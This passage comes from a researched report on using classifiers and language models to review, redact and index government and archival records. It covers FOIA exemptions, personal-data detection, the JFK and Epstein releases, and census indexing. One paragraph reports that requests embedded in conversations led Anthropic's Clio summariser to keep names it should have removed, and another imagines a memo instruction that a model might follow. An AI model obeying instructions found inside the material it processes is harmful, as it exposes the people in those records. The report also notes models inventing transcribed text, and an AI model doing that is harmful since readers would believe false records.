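| Labels used for training and testing | Best classifier's F1 | F1 if everything is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Same lawyer, same official's files | 70–83% | 39–68% |
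| Same lawyer, different official's files | 54–57% | 39–49% |
| Different lawyer, same official's files | 53–78% | 48–68% |
| Different lawyer, different official's files | 58–74% | 39–68% |

The classifiers did well on files like those they were trained on and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Scores varied widely, partly because about half the paragraphs in one batch were exempt, which makes a high score easier to get. The team also removed email headers and signature blocks, which nobody would withhold under this privilege. After that, in tests with a different lawyer or a different official's files, the classifiers did no better than if they had labeled everything exempt.

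The weights in one of the models suggest why. Some of the words that counted most towards "exempt" are typical of advice, such as "option", "idea" and "think". Others were "vouchers" and "accreditation", and the words that counted most against it included "radiation" and "prisoner", all of which were subjects in Kagan's files. The classifier had partly learned which subjects Kagan's colleagues gave advice about, which is little help in classifying anyone else's files.

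Hand-written rules did worse still. Before marking any paragraphs, the first lawyer had listed 12 words likely to indicate an exempt paragraph, including "recommendation", "frank" and "candid". A search for these words found between 29% and 39% of the exempt paragraphs. Of the 12, only "option" was also among the words the trained model relied on most.

Agencies face a harder decision than the one in this test. Since 2016, they have been allowed to withhold a passage only if they can foresee that releasing it would cause harm. Baron and colleagues left out this requirement because it depends on current events and policy, which no classifier can find in the document.

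### What language models achieve

In an early test in 2023, Baron and two colleagues asked ChatGPT about the same privilege and found it no better than the older classifiers, though its explanations seemed helpful. Language models might have been expected to do better, since they consider a whole passage and don't have to learn from one official's files.

Larooij and Graus returned to the question in 2026 with newer models, using about 4,500 sentences from the Kagan and Rice files. Experts had marked 29% of these sentences as deliberative regardless of context. For example, a suggestion that the president could announce a new childcare programme counts as deliberative, but a statement about how many prisoners may be wrongly receiving benefits does not. The two models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model from Google, and Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an office's own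 hardware. Running a model locally matters because agencies often cannot send unreviewed records to an outside company, for legal or political reasons.

The numbers of sentences in this table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Exempt sentences missed | Other sentences wrongly marked exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62% | 72% | about 360 | about 570 |
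| BERT | 73% | 71% | about 370 | about 340 |
| Qwen, simple question | 71% | 46% | about 700 | about 240 |
| Qwen, with reasoning steps and examples | 54% | 80% | about 260 | about 870 |
| Gemini, simple question | 55% | 81% | about 250 | about 840 |

Qwen did poorly when the researchers only asked it whether a sentence was deliberative. It found far more of the exempt sentences when they told it to work through whether the decision had been made yet and whether the sentence was opinion or fact, and showed it five examples it had got wrong. Gemini did about as well without either the steps or the examples.

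Whether this is an improvement on BERT depends on which kind of error matters more. The two language models missed about 120 fewer exempt sentences than BERT but wrongly marked about 500 more. Larooij and Graus prefer the language models because they consider a missed exemption worse than an unnecessary one, and they chose a score that gives recall more weight. A journalist waiting for the documents might well prefer BERT because it wrongly marks fewer sentences as exempt.

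The comparison also slightly favours BERT and logistic regression, which had trained on other sentences from the same files. A department would not have such sentences for a new collection. On the batch where the older methods had performed worst, logistic regression found 60% of the exempt sentences and BERT 57%, while Qwen found 75% and Gemini up to 83%. Language models may therefore be most useful on unfamiliar files, where Baron and colleagues' classifiers performed poorly.

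Recall fell when a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answers and a third settled any disagreement. It dropped from 80% to 46% for Qwen and from 76% to 73% for Gemini.

Larooij and Graus also examined the sentences that the models classified correctly in every version of the test. About 85% of the deliberative ones contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the others, and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should", compared with 17%. The models can evidently recognise the language of advice. That is useful for the deliberative process privilege, which protects a type of statement, but it would not help with the sentence about Mr Haddad, whose wording does not show that it is sensitive. The models were also given each sentence alone, whereas a reviewer would read the whole document. Neither model is among the strongest available, so a better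 one might well score higher, but it would still rely on labels from two experts who disagreed on one paragraph in six.

### Learning caution from past decisions

Suppose reviewers closed 100 of 1,000 records when only 60 of those 100 needed closing. A classifier that copied the reviewers perfectly would close 100 of the next 1,000. It would have 100% precision and recall when tested against the reviewers' labels, but only 60% precision when measured against what the law requires. The usual test cannot reveal the 40 unnecessary closures because the training and test labels both reflect the reviewers' excessive caution.

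Past decisions are likely to lean towards withholding. Gollins and colleagues note that some countries' laws let a department close a large group of records as a precaution when checking them all would cost too much. If a department used such a group to train a classifier, every harmless document in it would be labelled sensitive in the training data. Individual reviewers also have more reason to fear releasing too much than withholding too much, because releasing an informant's name can get somebody killed, while withholding a dull memo rarely has any consequences for the reviewer.

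Baron and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the labels of the second, stricter lawyer and tested it on other Kagan files that the first lawyer had marked. It found 91% of the paragraphs that the first lawyer considered exempt. But the first lawyer would have released 63% of the paragraphs it marked as exempt, compared with 68% if it had marked every paragraph exempt. The second lawyer's strictness is only part of the explanation, because the training and test files also dealt with different subjects.

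Caution can also grow over time. If reviewers accept most of a classifier's suggestions and the department then uses their decisions as new training data, the classifier is partly trained on its own output. Souza and colleagues proposed a system that would give every new message the predicted security classification unless the sender changed it. They expected the system to correct itself as people found mistakes. This would work only if officials lowered markings that were too high as often as they raised markings that were too low, but they have much less reason to lower them.

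McDonald and colleagues describe a classifier that wrongly learns to associate an ethnic group with terrorism, leading a department to try to close a disproportionate number of records about that group. In Britain this could break the Equality Act 2010. A model trained on the 1970s cables would probably learn to treat the names of Middle Eastern countries as signs of secrecy, and might then flag a file about Lebanese shopkeepers in London as sensitive. A risk score for countries, like the one in the Glasgow classifier, could have a similar effect.

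McDonald and colleagues recommend using training data that reflects the real proportions of each group, and continuing to check the predictions once a system is in use. British departments must apply for permission to keep a sensitive record closed, and statistics on these applications are public. Outsiders could use these statistics to look for this kind of bias if they also showed who the records were about.

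### Tools in use and the argument over secrecy

FCDO Services, which reviews the British foreign ministry's files before they go to The National Archives, began building a program in 2018 to help its reviewers work faster, and launched the first version in April 2019. The program learned from the reviewers' experience and past decisions, according to FCDO Services' *Using AI to process digital records*. It could therefore have learned their caution too. A year after the launch, FCDO Services was testing whether the program would also work for the Treasury. Baron and colleagues' results suggest that the program needs a fresh test there, because a classifier can do well on one official's files and badly on those of a colleague in the same office. FCDO Services gives no error rates in its account.

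American agencies are adopting similar tools for FOIA requests. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation into them from September 2026. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a tool from Google, the Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing its own, called FRED, with a contractor that the report does not name. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026) reported on 30 November that HHS was testing AI on requests. Unlike the State Department's program for old cables, these tools only make recommendations, which staff review.

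Agencies defend these tools mainly by pointing to delay. FOIA requires a response within 20 days, but requesters can wait months. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has spent more than a decade litigating requests for journalists, reports in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the government received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than ten years earlier. Its backlog was also the largest ever. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. Many reporters no longer use FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. A record that arrives a year late is as little use to them as one that was withheld, so a faster tool could increase what the public learns even if it withheld a little too much.

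But the delays are partly the government's choice. Kevin Bell points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit* that HHS closed the entire FOIA office of the Centers for Disease Control and cut most of the FOIA staff at two of its other agencies. The White House budget office has explained that "we choose to hire ICE officers instead of FOIA processors", referring to the immigration enforcement agency. The cuts also weaken the agencies' main safeguard by leaving fewer people to check the software's recommendations.

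Critics fear that the tools will hide more than the law allows. One FOIA expert told the *Post* that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". Existing practice already withholds some material needlessly and releases some that should be protected. Yildirim notes that when the Justice Department released its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a congressman complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions", and that other passages exposed information about the victims.

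HHS is the only one of these bodies with a known error rate. Its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") reports a rate below 5% for the records submitted to the department for review. The figure is hard to interpret because the overview does not define an error. The rate could be a share of pages, of redactions or of all the words in a document, and it might not count unnecessary redactions.

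In the main example, the software processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. HHS says staff found no unredacted name, personal address or identifying number on the pages they checked, but it doesn't say how many that was. More importantly, a program that blacked out every line would pass the same test. HHS gives no figure for how much text the software hid unnecessarily, which is the critics' concern.

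HHS also says that its analysts review and approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, 148,813 redactions would take one person more than 200 hours, and five seconds is very little time to decide whether a passage is a trade secret. A thorough review would therefore use up much of the time the software saves. If analysts instead approve redactions by the page or batch, the software is in practice making many of the decisions.

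No central rules fill this gap. In 2024 a subcommittee of the government's FOIA advisory committee, on which Marshall served, asked the Justice Department for guidance on using AI in FOIA work, but the department had issued none by the end of September 2026. The budget office's 2025 memo on AI requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, but FOIA processing is not on its list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

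Marshall wants agencies to test whether a tool gets more releasable information to the public, and sooner. An agency could begin by asking reviewers to check a sample of the software's redactions and count those the law did not require. It would need at least two reviewers, because two experts can disagree about one paragraph in six, and it should publish how often the reviewers agreed.

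## Finding and removing personal data

Software that detects personal data has to complete several steps, and a mistake at any one of them can leave the data in the released record. Even so, personal data should be the easiest kind of sensitive information for software to find. A Social Security number, which identifies an American to the tax and benefits authorities, always has nine digits, and most names are easy to recognize.

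Suppose an archive wants to release a typed memo from 1975. The memo says a Senate committee has hired June Long, gives her Social Security number and home address, and names the committee's chairman. The archive should remove the number and address but leave the chairman's name.

### From a scanned page to a black box

A scan of the memo is a picture until software converts it to text, a process called optical character recognition. If the page is a faint carbon copy, the software may read a 1 as the letter l or a 5 as an S, and it may skip handwriting in the margin. The later steps search only the converted text, so they find no personal data on a page that the software could not read, even if the page contains some.

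Files created on a computer can cause the same problem. The US Justice Department used software to highlight names in its files on Jeffrey Epstein, but its *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026) warned reviewers that the highlighting did not work in Excel files or images.

Next, the detector looks for data with a fixed format. The usual pattern for a Social Security number is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. If the scan turned a digit into a letter, the pattern does not match. A looser pattern would also match numbers typed without hyphens, but it would match nine-digit invoice numbers too.

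In their research review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at the Intersection of Privacy and Archives*, Khuhro, Gilmore and colleagues (2024) call data of this kind "low-hanging fruit". Ethnicity and sexual orientation are much harder to detect because they have no standard format and a passage may reveal them only through context.

Names have no fixed format either, so the detector uses named entity recognition, which labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these, based on the word itself and the words around it. "June Long" is difficult because June is also a month and "long" is an adjective. "Ms June Long" would be easier, but forms and lists often give names without such clues.

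The detector must then select which items to remove. Davisson (2025) told a congressional task force in *Statement of John Davisson* that the US National Archives ordinarily withholds information about a living person if releasing it would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The memo does not show whether June Long is still alive.

The Epstein protocol shows how complicated these rules can become. Reviewers had to remove the names of victims, and of relatives or associates who could identify them. They also had to remove the names of most government employees, but not Senate-confirmed officials. They kept defence lawyers' names but removed their phone numbers. A few people had testified in court using common first names as pseudonyms. The department left these off its list of names to highlight because they were so common, so reviewers had to work out from context whether each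 one referred to a protected witness.

The protocol used a simpler rule for photographs. Reviewers could not tell from a picture whether a woman was a victim, so they had to cover the face of every woman except Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell and well-known public figures. A rule like this hides more than necessary, but it doesn't require reviewers to know who each person is.

Finally, the software or a reviewer applies the redactions. A PDF stores text separately from any shapes drawn over it, so a name under a black rectangle stays in the file unless the software also deletes the characters. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* describes how readers recovered hidden text from some documents, including an exhibit from a civil case over Epstein's estate, by copying it into a word processor. The newspaper could not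 establish how many other documents had the same fault.

An archive can check a redacted file by extracting its text and searching for every name it meant to remove. This would find names left beneath a black box, but not names that the detector missed, because those would not be on the list of names to search for.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

If an agency releases 10,000 pages with five protected names on each, a detector with 99% recall finds 49,500 of the 50,000 names and misses 500. The table gives the results for three levels of recall, assuming that every name is equally easy to find and that misses are independent.

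| Recall | Names left in | Pages with at least one name left in | Chance of exposure for a person named 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,500 | about 2,260 | 64% |
| 99% | 500 | about 490 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 50 | about 50 | 2% |

The last column matters most to the people in the records. If a transcript names a witness 20 times and the agency removes 19 of those names, a reader can use the remaining one to fill in the gaps, so the 19 correct redactions don't protect the witness.

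In the Epstein files, the department removed a survivor's name from a transcript of her testimony about years of abuse everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name, according to DW's *Epstein files* (2026).

In practice, a detector that misses an unusual name in one sentence is likely to miss it again in the next, so misses are not independent. Suppose the 50,000 names belong to 2,500 people, each named 20 times. If the 500 misses fell at random, about 455 people would be exposed, most of them once. If the detector instead missed every mention of certain names, only 25 people would be exposed, but all 20 mentions of each would remain. Recall is 99% in both cases, so it does not show how many people the agency has exposed or who they are.

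### Whose names the software misses

In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three widely available tools: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's open-source Presidio. They took 32 sentences from real customer service chats, such as "this was from" followed by a name, and inserted thousands of different names.

The names came from American mortgage applications, New York birth records and the membership of Congress. In the first two sets, the researchers assigned a name to a racial or ethnic group if more than 75% of the people with that name were in the group. The table shows the share of names that each tool missed.

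| Names tested | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applicants: Asian and Pacific Islander | 38% | 51% | 29% |
| Mortgage applicants: White, similarly common names | 25% | 19% | 26% |
| New York births: Black | 29% | 56% | 33% |
| New York births: White | 27% | 29% | 26% |
| Congress: Asian and Pacific Islander | 23% | 12% | 12% |
| Congress: White and other | 12% | 7% | 8% |

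Google's differences are statistically significant in all three pairs. Amazon's are significant for the mortgage applicants and Congress, and none of Presidio's are. All the tools did better on the names of members of Congress, probably because these were full names and the others were first names only.

The gaps did not always favour White names. In another set of similarly common names from the mortgage data, Amazon's tool missed 28% of Hispanic names, 21% of White ones and 20% of Black ones. An agency therefore cannot assume that one tool's bias will appear in another.

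The tools had trouble finding short names and names that are also ordinary words. The Asian names they missed most often included "In", "My" and "So". On average, the tools missed 42% of first names with another meaning in English and 24% of the rest. But these features did not fully explain the difference between groups. The tools missed "Egypt", a mainly Black name in the data, more often than "Georgia", a mainly White one, although both are also place names.

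*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test on much longer documents. The researchers made templates from 100 hospital discharge records and filled them with names that varied by race, gender, popularity and the decade in which they were popular. They then tested nine tools on the resulting 16,000 notes, which contained 116,160 names.

Recall ranged from 63% for spaCy, a popular free program, to 97% for another called flair. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft tools all found White and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. Averaged across the nine tools, recall was higher for White first names that occurred only five times in the 2000s than for much more common Asian ones. The two full names the tools missed most often both began with "An", which is both an Asian first name and an English word.

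Xiao and colleagues measured racial gaps as the average distance between each group's recall and overall recall. Most of these gaps were smaller than those Mansfield and colleagues found. The largest was 4.5 percentage points, for NeuroNER, a tool trained on medical records, even though its overall recall was 94%. Philter, which uses hand-written rules, had almost no racial gap, but 77% of the words it marked as names were not names, so using it would have made the notes much harder to read.

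Training on more varied names improved recall. Xiao and colleagues retrained spaCy on medical text containing names from all the groups, and its recall on names it had not seen rose from 62% to 95%. NeuroNER's recall rose from 95% to 98%, and its racial gap fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. When the team trained NeuroNER on the same text with only popular names, its recall fell to 87% and the racial gap widened to 6.5 points.

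### Whether language models do better

A large language model might recognise an unfamiliar name from the rest of the sentence. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested this with over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or medical syndrome. One was the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into short passages where it could refer to either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site.

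They compared 12 language models and two older kinds of tool on these names and on 200 popular American first names. GPT-5 found 97% of the popular names but only 72% of the ambiguous ones, and just 12% of names that resembled minerals. The best of the large models, GPT-5-mini, found 86% of the ambiguous names. The older tool flair found 83%, so replacing it with a language model would not necessarily have improved protection.

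The researchers deliberately made the passages difficult, and 204 people given the same kind of passage recognised only about two-thirds of the ambiguous names as human. The models would probably have higher recall on ordinary letters, which often include titles and job descriptions. But the models sometimes left a name out of their answers, whereas a person who misclassifies a name has at least noticed it.

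Pham and colleagues later found that newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, had closed much of the gap, finding 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names and nearly all the popular ones. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 78% to 95% when the researchers added a warning about unusual names and an example to its prompt. However, the example closely resembled the test passages, so an archive with less predictable documents should expect a smaller improvement.

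Unlike older detectors, language models can also mistake text in a document for an instruction. Pham and colleagues showed this with the prompts for Clio, a system the AI company Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its chatbot without including people's names. When a conversation contained a request to keep an ambiguous name intact, the share of summaries that included the name rose from 4% to 18%. The request made no difference for popular names.

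Government correspondence contains many requests that a language model could wrongly follow when removing personal data. For example, a 1990s memo might tell a typist to keep an informant's surname exactly as written, and the model could then leave the surname in.

Pham and colleagues grouped names by spelling, not by race, so their results do not show how far newer models have narrowed the racial gaps. None of the three studies used government records. Mansfield and colleagues tested the names of members of Congress in customer service sentences. They found no mainly Native American names in the mortgage data, and Congress had only three members in the Indigenous group, too few for a statistical comparison.

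Khuhro and colleagues found a wider lack of adequate ways to measure whether privacy tools are good enough for archives. An archive could develop its own test using Xiao and colleagues' method. Staff would take a few hundred of the archive's documents, replace the names with names from the communities that appear in the collection, and count how many names the detector missed for each community.

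### The Kennedy files

In March 2025 the US government released more than 60,000 pages of records on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The *Washington Post* found about 3,500 Social Security numbers in them, according to the National Law Review's *Personal Information Released in JFK Files* (2025). The numbers, many of them duplicates, belonged to more than 400 people.

Davisson, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, described the victims of the release as former congressional staff and other officials. Some had little to do with the assassination. KSL's *People named in JFK documents not happy personal information was released* reported that one man's details were in papers about his work for a Senate committee that investigated abuses of power in the 1970s.

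The release of the JFK files was rushed. President Trump promised on a Monday to release them the next day. The Justice Department ordered its national security lawyers to review 400 to 500 documents each, according to KSL's *Justice Department orders national security lawyers to review JFK documents*. Sources told ABC News that lawyers from across the national security division read through the night.

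The National Archives already knew where many of the Social Security numbers were. It had searched the collection for those of living people, and Davisson told the task force that the 2025 versions of many records showed personal information that earlier published versions had redacted. Finding the data was therefore not the main difficulty. A program could have compared each new page with the earlier version and listed every redaction that had disappeared. A pattern search would have suited the numbers that nobody had found before, at least on pages with legible scans.

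The day after publishing the records, the government began screening them for Social Security numbers. It offered the people affected credit monitoring and new numbers. The White House did not respond when reporters asked why the numbers were left visible, so it is unclear whether someone decided to remove the old redactions or failed to notice they were gone.

It is also unknown whether automated tools contributed to the mistake. That June, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said AI had helped release records on the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy much faster than if people had read every page. Her example, in ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), was searching for material that could be sensitive for living relatives. She did not say whether the tools had processed the March release or searched for Social Security numbers. The accounts of lawyers reading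 overnight show that people reviewed at least some of that release.

### The Epstein files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act required the Justice Department to publish its records on Epstein but allowed it to withhold information that identified his victims. The department published the largest part on 30 January 2026. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said it had released over 3.5 million pages in total, according to OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026). If each page had contained one protected name, a review that caught 99% of the names would have left over 35,000 visible.

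Lawyers for the victims told a New York judge that the release had turned nearly 100 lives "upside down". The Associated Press (2026) reported that three days after publishing the files, the department said it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media items. The exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs showing the faces of possible victims. In a separate review with other news organisations, the Associated Press found visible bank account and Social Security numbers.

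The department used a review program that highlighted names from a confidential list of victims in the documents, as its protocol of 4 January describes. The protocol warned that the program might miss misspelled names and might highlight people who were not victims. It told reviewers to read each whole document and to report any victim who was not on the list. Reviewers, not the program, marked the redactions.

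The list was incomplete. WUFT (2026) reported that the department told judges in February that victims and their lawyers had supplied more names, nicknames, email addresses and relatives' names, which staff were also searching for. A program that matches names against a list cannot find those missing from it. The reviewers were supposed to catch such names from the context.

The Justice Department expected each of 232 reviewers in its Criminal Division to read 1,000 pages a day, which allows less than 30 seconds a page in an eight-hour day. More than two-thirds of them fell short, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026). At the expected speed, a reviewer would probably look mainly at the highlighted names, and would be more likely to miss a nickname on the last page of a transcript.

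The department may also have used more advanced tools. Keough (2025), citing unnamed federal prosecutors, reported in *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions* that the department had searched nearly all the documents with its own program and AI software from Veritone, which it also uses for freedom of information requests. The protocol does not name either program, and Keough's report came out in December 2025, before the largest release, so it is unclear whether AI missed any of the exposed names.

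The department blamed the exposures on "technical or human error", which does not distinguish the software's mistakes from the reviewers'. The published files suggest that both the searching and the checking failed. DW found two copies of a recorded call to an official tip line. The department had bleeped out the caller's phone number in one, but listeners could hear the caller's full name and contact details in the other. A program that compared the copies could have found the difference without knowing who the caller was.

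Withdrawing a file does not remove the copies that other people have made. DW compared the files on the department's website in mid-February with a set that a preservation project had saved earlier, and found that more than 500,000 had disappeared. The department later restored some files with more redactions, but anyone with the older copies could still see what it had removed. In July, DW still found dozens of files on the official site that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants.

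In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the administration for botching the release, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). More evidence about the review is emerging from a lawsuit by the podcast host Katie Phang, as Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reported that month. The department's inspector general is examining how staff identified and redacted sensitive material and how they handled complaints after publication, according to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Compliance*. The audit could establish which names the software failed to highlight and which highlighted names reviewers saw but did not remove.

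## Indexing and describing records automatically

After an archive opens a record, readers still have to find it. Archivists used to write indexes by hand, listing the people, places and subjects in each file. Software can now do this in four steps, and a mistake in one step carries into the next.

Suppose an archive scans a handwritten letter from 1931 in which a Mrs Okafor complains to a harbour office about the price of fishing licences. One program converts the image to text. A second picks out the names and places, using the same method agencies use to find names for redaction. A third assigns subject terms, usually from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of approved terms such as "Fisheries". Finally, a search engine stores a list of the records that contain each name, place and term.

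If the first program misreads the surname "Okafor" as "Okater", the second may still recognise it as a name, and the search engine will file the letter under the wrong spelling. A descendant who searches for "Okafor" will get no results and can't tell whether the letter exists.

### The 1950 census

The US National Archives opened the 1950 census to the public on 1 April 2022, with a name index made by machine. About 140,000 census takers had written down the details of more than 151 million people on 6.4 million pages. According to AWS, Amazon's software extracted about 130 million names from those pages. If each name belongs to a different person, more than 20 million people have no entry of their own.

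Before the release, an official at the archive called the software "about as good as the human eye" but gave no error rate (Macchi, 2021, *1950 Census Release Will Offer Enhanced Digital Access, Public Collaboration Opportunity*). The National Archives' *1950 Census Transcription Projects*, which asks volunteers to correct the index, says only that the index is "not 100% accurate".

Genealogists were still impressed. In *OCRing the 1950 census*, Fulton (2022) describes finding three of her four grandparents through the index. Judy Russell writes in The Legal Genealogist's *1950 census site is no joke* (2022) that she found all four households she looked for in less than an hour.

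Russell's parents were the hardest to find. She read 34 pages for the district where she expected them to be without finding them. Searching their county for their surname, Geissler, gave no results because the software had indexed Hugo and Hazel Geissler as "Hugar and Hegel Guisler". She found the family by searching for her sister's first name and going through the 26 results. They lived in a different district, so even an index with such errors was more useful than browsing.

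Russell later found that a search for "Geisler", with one s, did bring up the family. Many search engines allow small differences in spelling, which they measure by counting the letters that have to change. "Geisler" becomes "Guisler" with one change, while "Geissler" needs two. An engine that allowed one change would give the results Russell got. This kind of matching finds many misread names, but allowing more changes also returns more unrelated people.

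Fulton and Russell are professional genealogists and were looking for close relatives. Someone who knew only the surname Geissler might have given up after the first search.

Surnames are harder to index automatically because census takers often wrote them only once for each family. The 1950 index gives surnames mainly for heads of household and for people whose surname differed from the head's, according to the genealogy site Twelve Key (2022). The software tested in *DARE* (2022) read about 95% of first names in the 1916 Danish census correctly but only 87% of surnames, partly because many entries had a mark meaning "same as above" in place of a surname.

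If mistakes in the two names are independent, the software would get both right for about 83% of people. A historian following people from one census to the next would need both names to be right in both censuses, which would be true for only 69%. *HANA* (2021), which introduces a collection of 1.1 million handwritten names for training such software, gives inaccurate transcription as one reason why researchers have had trouble matching people even between two transcriptions of the same census. If the software misreads one group's names more often, that group will be under-represented in any history based on the matches.

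### Handwriting and unfamiliar names

Accuracy can be far lower where the software has had little suitable training. *REE-HDSC* (2024) reports that a program read only about 33% of the names of the dead correctly on death certificates from Curaçao, a former Dutch colony. Some readings were counted as wrong only because the name on the certificate did not match the one in the database that the researchers used to check the program. Retraining the program on names raised the figure to 60%. Newer records are not always easier to read, as the retrained program's accuracy was 68% for the 1830s but only 41% for the 1920s.

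The researchers also tried keeping only the names that a further test rated as probably correct. This left 63% of the names, of which 85% were right. For every 100 people, the full index would have 60 correct names and 40 wrong ones, while the filtered index would have about 54 correct names and nine wrong ones, with 37 people missing. The filter is useful for statistics but less so for the families of the 37, who could sometimes have found a misspelled entry but cannot find a missing one. For the 1920s, the filter would leave out 56 people in every 100.

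The Danish and Curaçao figures are not directly comparable, because the forms, handwriting and software all differed. But the gain from retraining shows how much transcription depends on suitable examples. Danish researchers could draw on more than a million names, and few small archives have anything similar for their own languages and scripts. At the next step, name detectors can miss even correctly transcribed names, and they miss some groups' names more often than others'.

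Software also tends to replace unusual entries with common ones. Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023), in *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, describe a program that read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census with 97% accuracy. It made more mistakes on the rarest codes and was biased towards the most frequent ones. A historian counting occupations from its output would therefore find too few people in unusual jobs.

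*Lighthouse* (2026) describes work on the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper editor and civil rights campaigner in South Carolina. Conventional software transcribed 19,504 of the documents in 2018, but it did badly on the handwriting and extracted only two words from one printed page. Newer language models that read images can produce more fluent text, but they sometimes invent it. The researchers preferred losing information to fabricating it. A reader can see that a page of random letters is wrong, but would probably believe an invented sentence about a real person, and a search engine would index that sentence like any other.

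### Names and titles are easier than subjects

Most of the careful tests of automatically assigned subject terms come from libraries. A book has a title page and a summary, which many government records lack, so archives should expect worse results from the same software.

The Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description* uses Maxine L. Margolis's *Little Brazil: An Ethnography of Brazilian Immigrants in New York City* to show how choosing subjects differs from finding names. A program can find the title and author by marking the right words in the text. But one suitable subject heading, "New York (N.Y.)—Social life and customs", may not appear anywhere in the book. To assign it, the program has to work out what the book is about and choose from about 450,000 possible subjects.

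The Library of Congress began its experiments in 2022 with about 23,000 ebooks that its staff had already catalogued. The models found authors, titles and identifying numbers with over 95% accuracy, according to the library's summary of the first phase, *Exploring Computational Description*. For genre terms, such as "novel", accuracy was below 30%.

Officials were less positive in the Library of Congress interview *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024). The library had set a target F1 score of 95%, which the models met only for the library's own control numbers. When asked to predict the subject headings that cataloguers had chosen, language models scored 26%. Annif, a subject-indexing program from the National Library of Finland, scored 35%. The task was difficult partly because half the subject terms appeared only once in the training data.

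Results have since improved, but not enough for the library to drop human review. In *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, Saccucci and Potter (August 2025) reported accuracy of up to 99% for titles and authors but below 50% for subjects and genres.

*Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test at the German National Library, which compared ten methods on 4,651 scholarly books using a vocabulary of 204,056 subjects, people, places and other terms. The table shows the best of the trained classifiers and a group of language models whose suggestions were combined. Each method was tested once on the book's title alone and once on its first 30,000 characters.

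| Measure | Classifier, title | Language models, title | Classifier, text | Language models, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 against librarians' existing terms | 47% | 38% | 40% | 36% |
| F1 with extra weight on rare terms | 42% | 38% | 34% | 36% |
| Score from librarians' ratings of the top five suggestions | 53% | 58% | 51% | 60% |

The books had about four subject terms each. If a program suggests four terms for such a book and two of them match, its F1 is 50%, slightly better than the best result in the first row.

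The scoring in the first row is strict because it counts sensible alternatives as mistakes. For the last row, librarians rated how useful each suggestion would be to someone searching for the book. The language models scored higher there because they made fewer completely wrong suggestions. They also did relatively well on rare terms, which a trained classifier has few examples to learn from. Specialised terms are often the most valuable, since a term like "Social history" is little help to a reader looking for a small community's history.

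However, the language models took about a second to process each title, nearly 100 times as long as the classifier, which the researchers judged too slow for everyday use. The models were fairly small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably score higher.

Newer models still have trouble with controlled vocabularies. *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?* (Han, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini by having them catalog the same seven publications twice, eight months apart. In the second round, the models wrote more accurate and complete records, and usually entered "Not Available" for missing details that they had previously made up. All four still had difficulty assigning subject terms correctly. Seven publications are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result agrees with the larger tests.

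A language model often writes a subject heading that looks right but breaks the rules. "Architecture – Ontario – Toronto – History – 20th century" is a valid Library of Congress heading because each part is on an approved list and the parts are in the prescribed order. In *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, Chan (2026) connected Anthropic's model Claude to the library's live lists to look up each term. This helps the model avoid inventing terms. But the rules for combining terms are in a separate manual of more than 300 instruction sheets, and Chan's early tests showed that looking up terms was not enough.

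An invalid heading separates records that belong together. If a model puts one file under "Fisheries" and a related file under "Fishing industry", a reader who chooses either term misses the other file.

### Old terms and old descriptions

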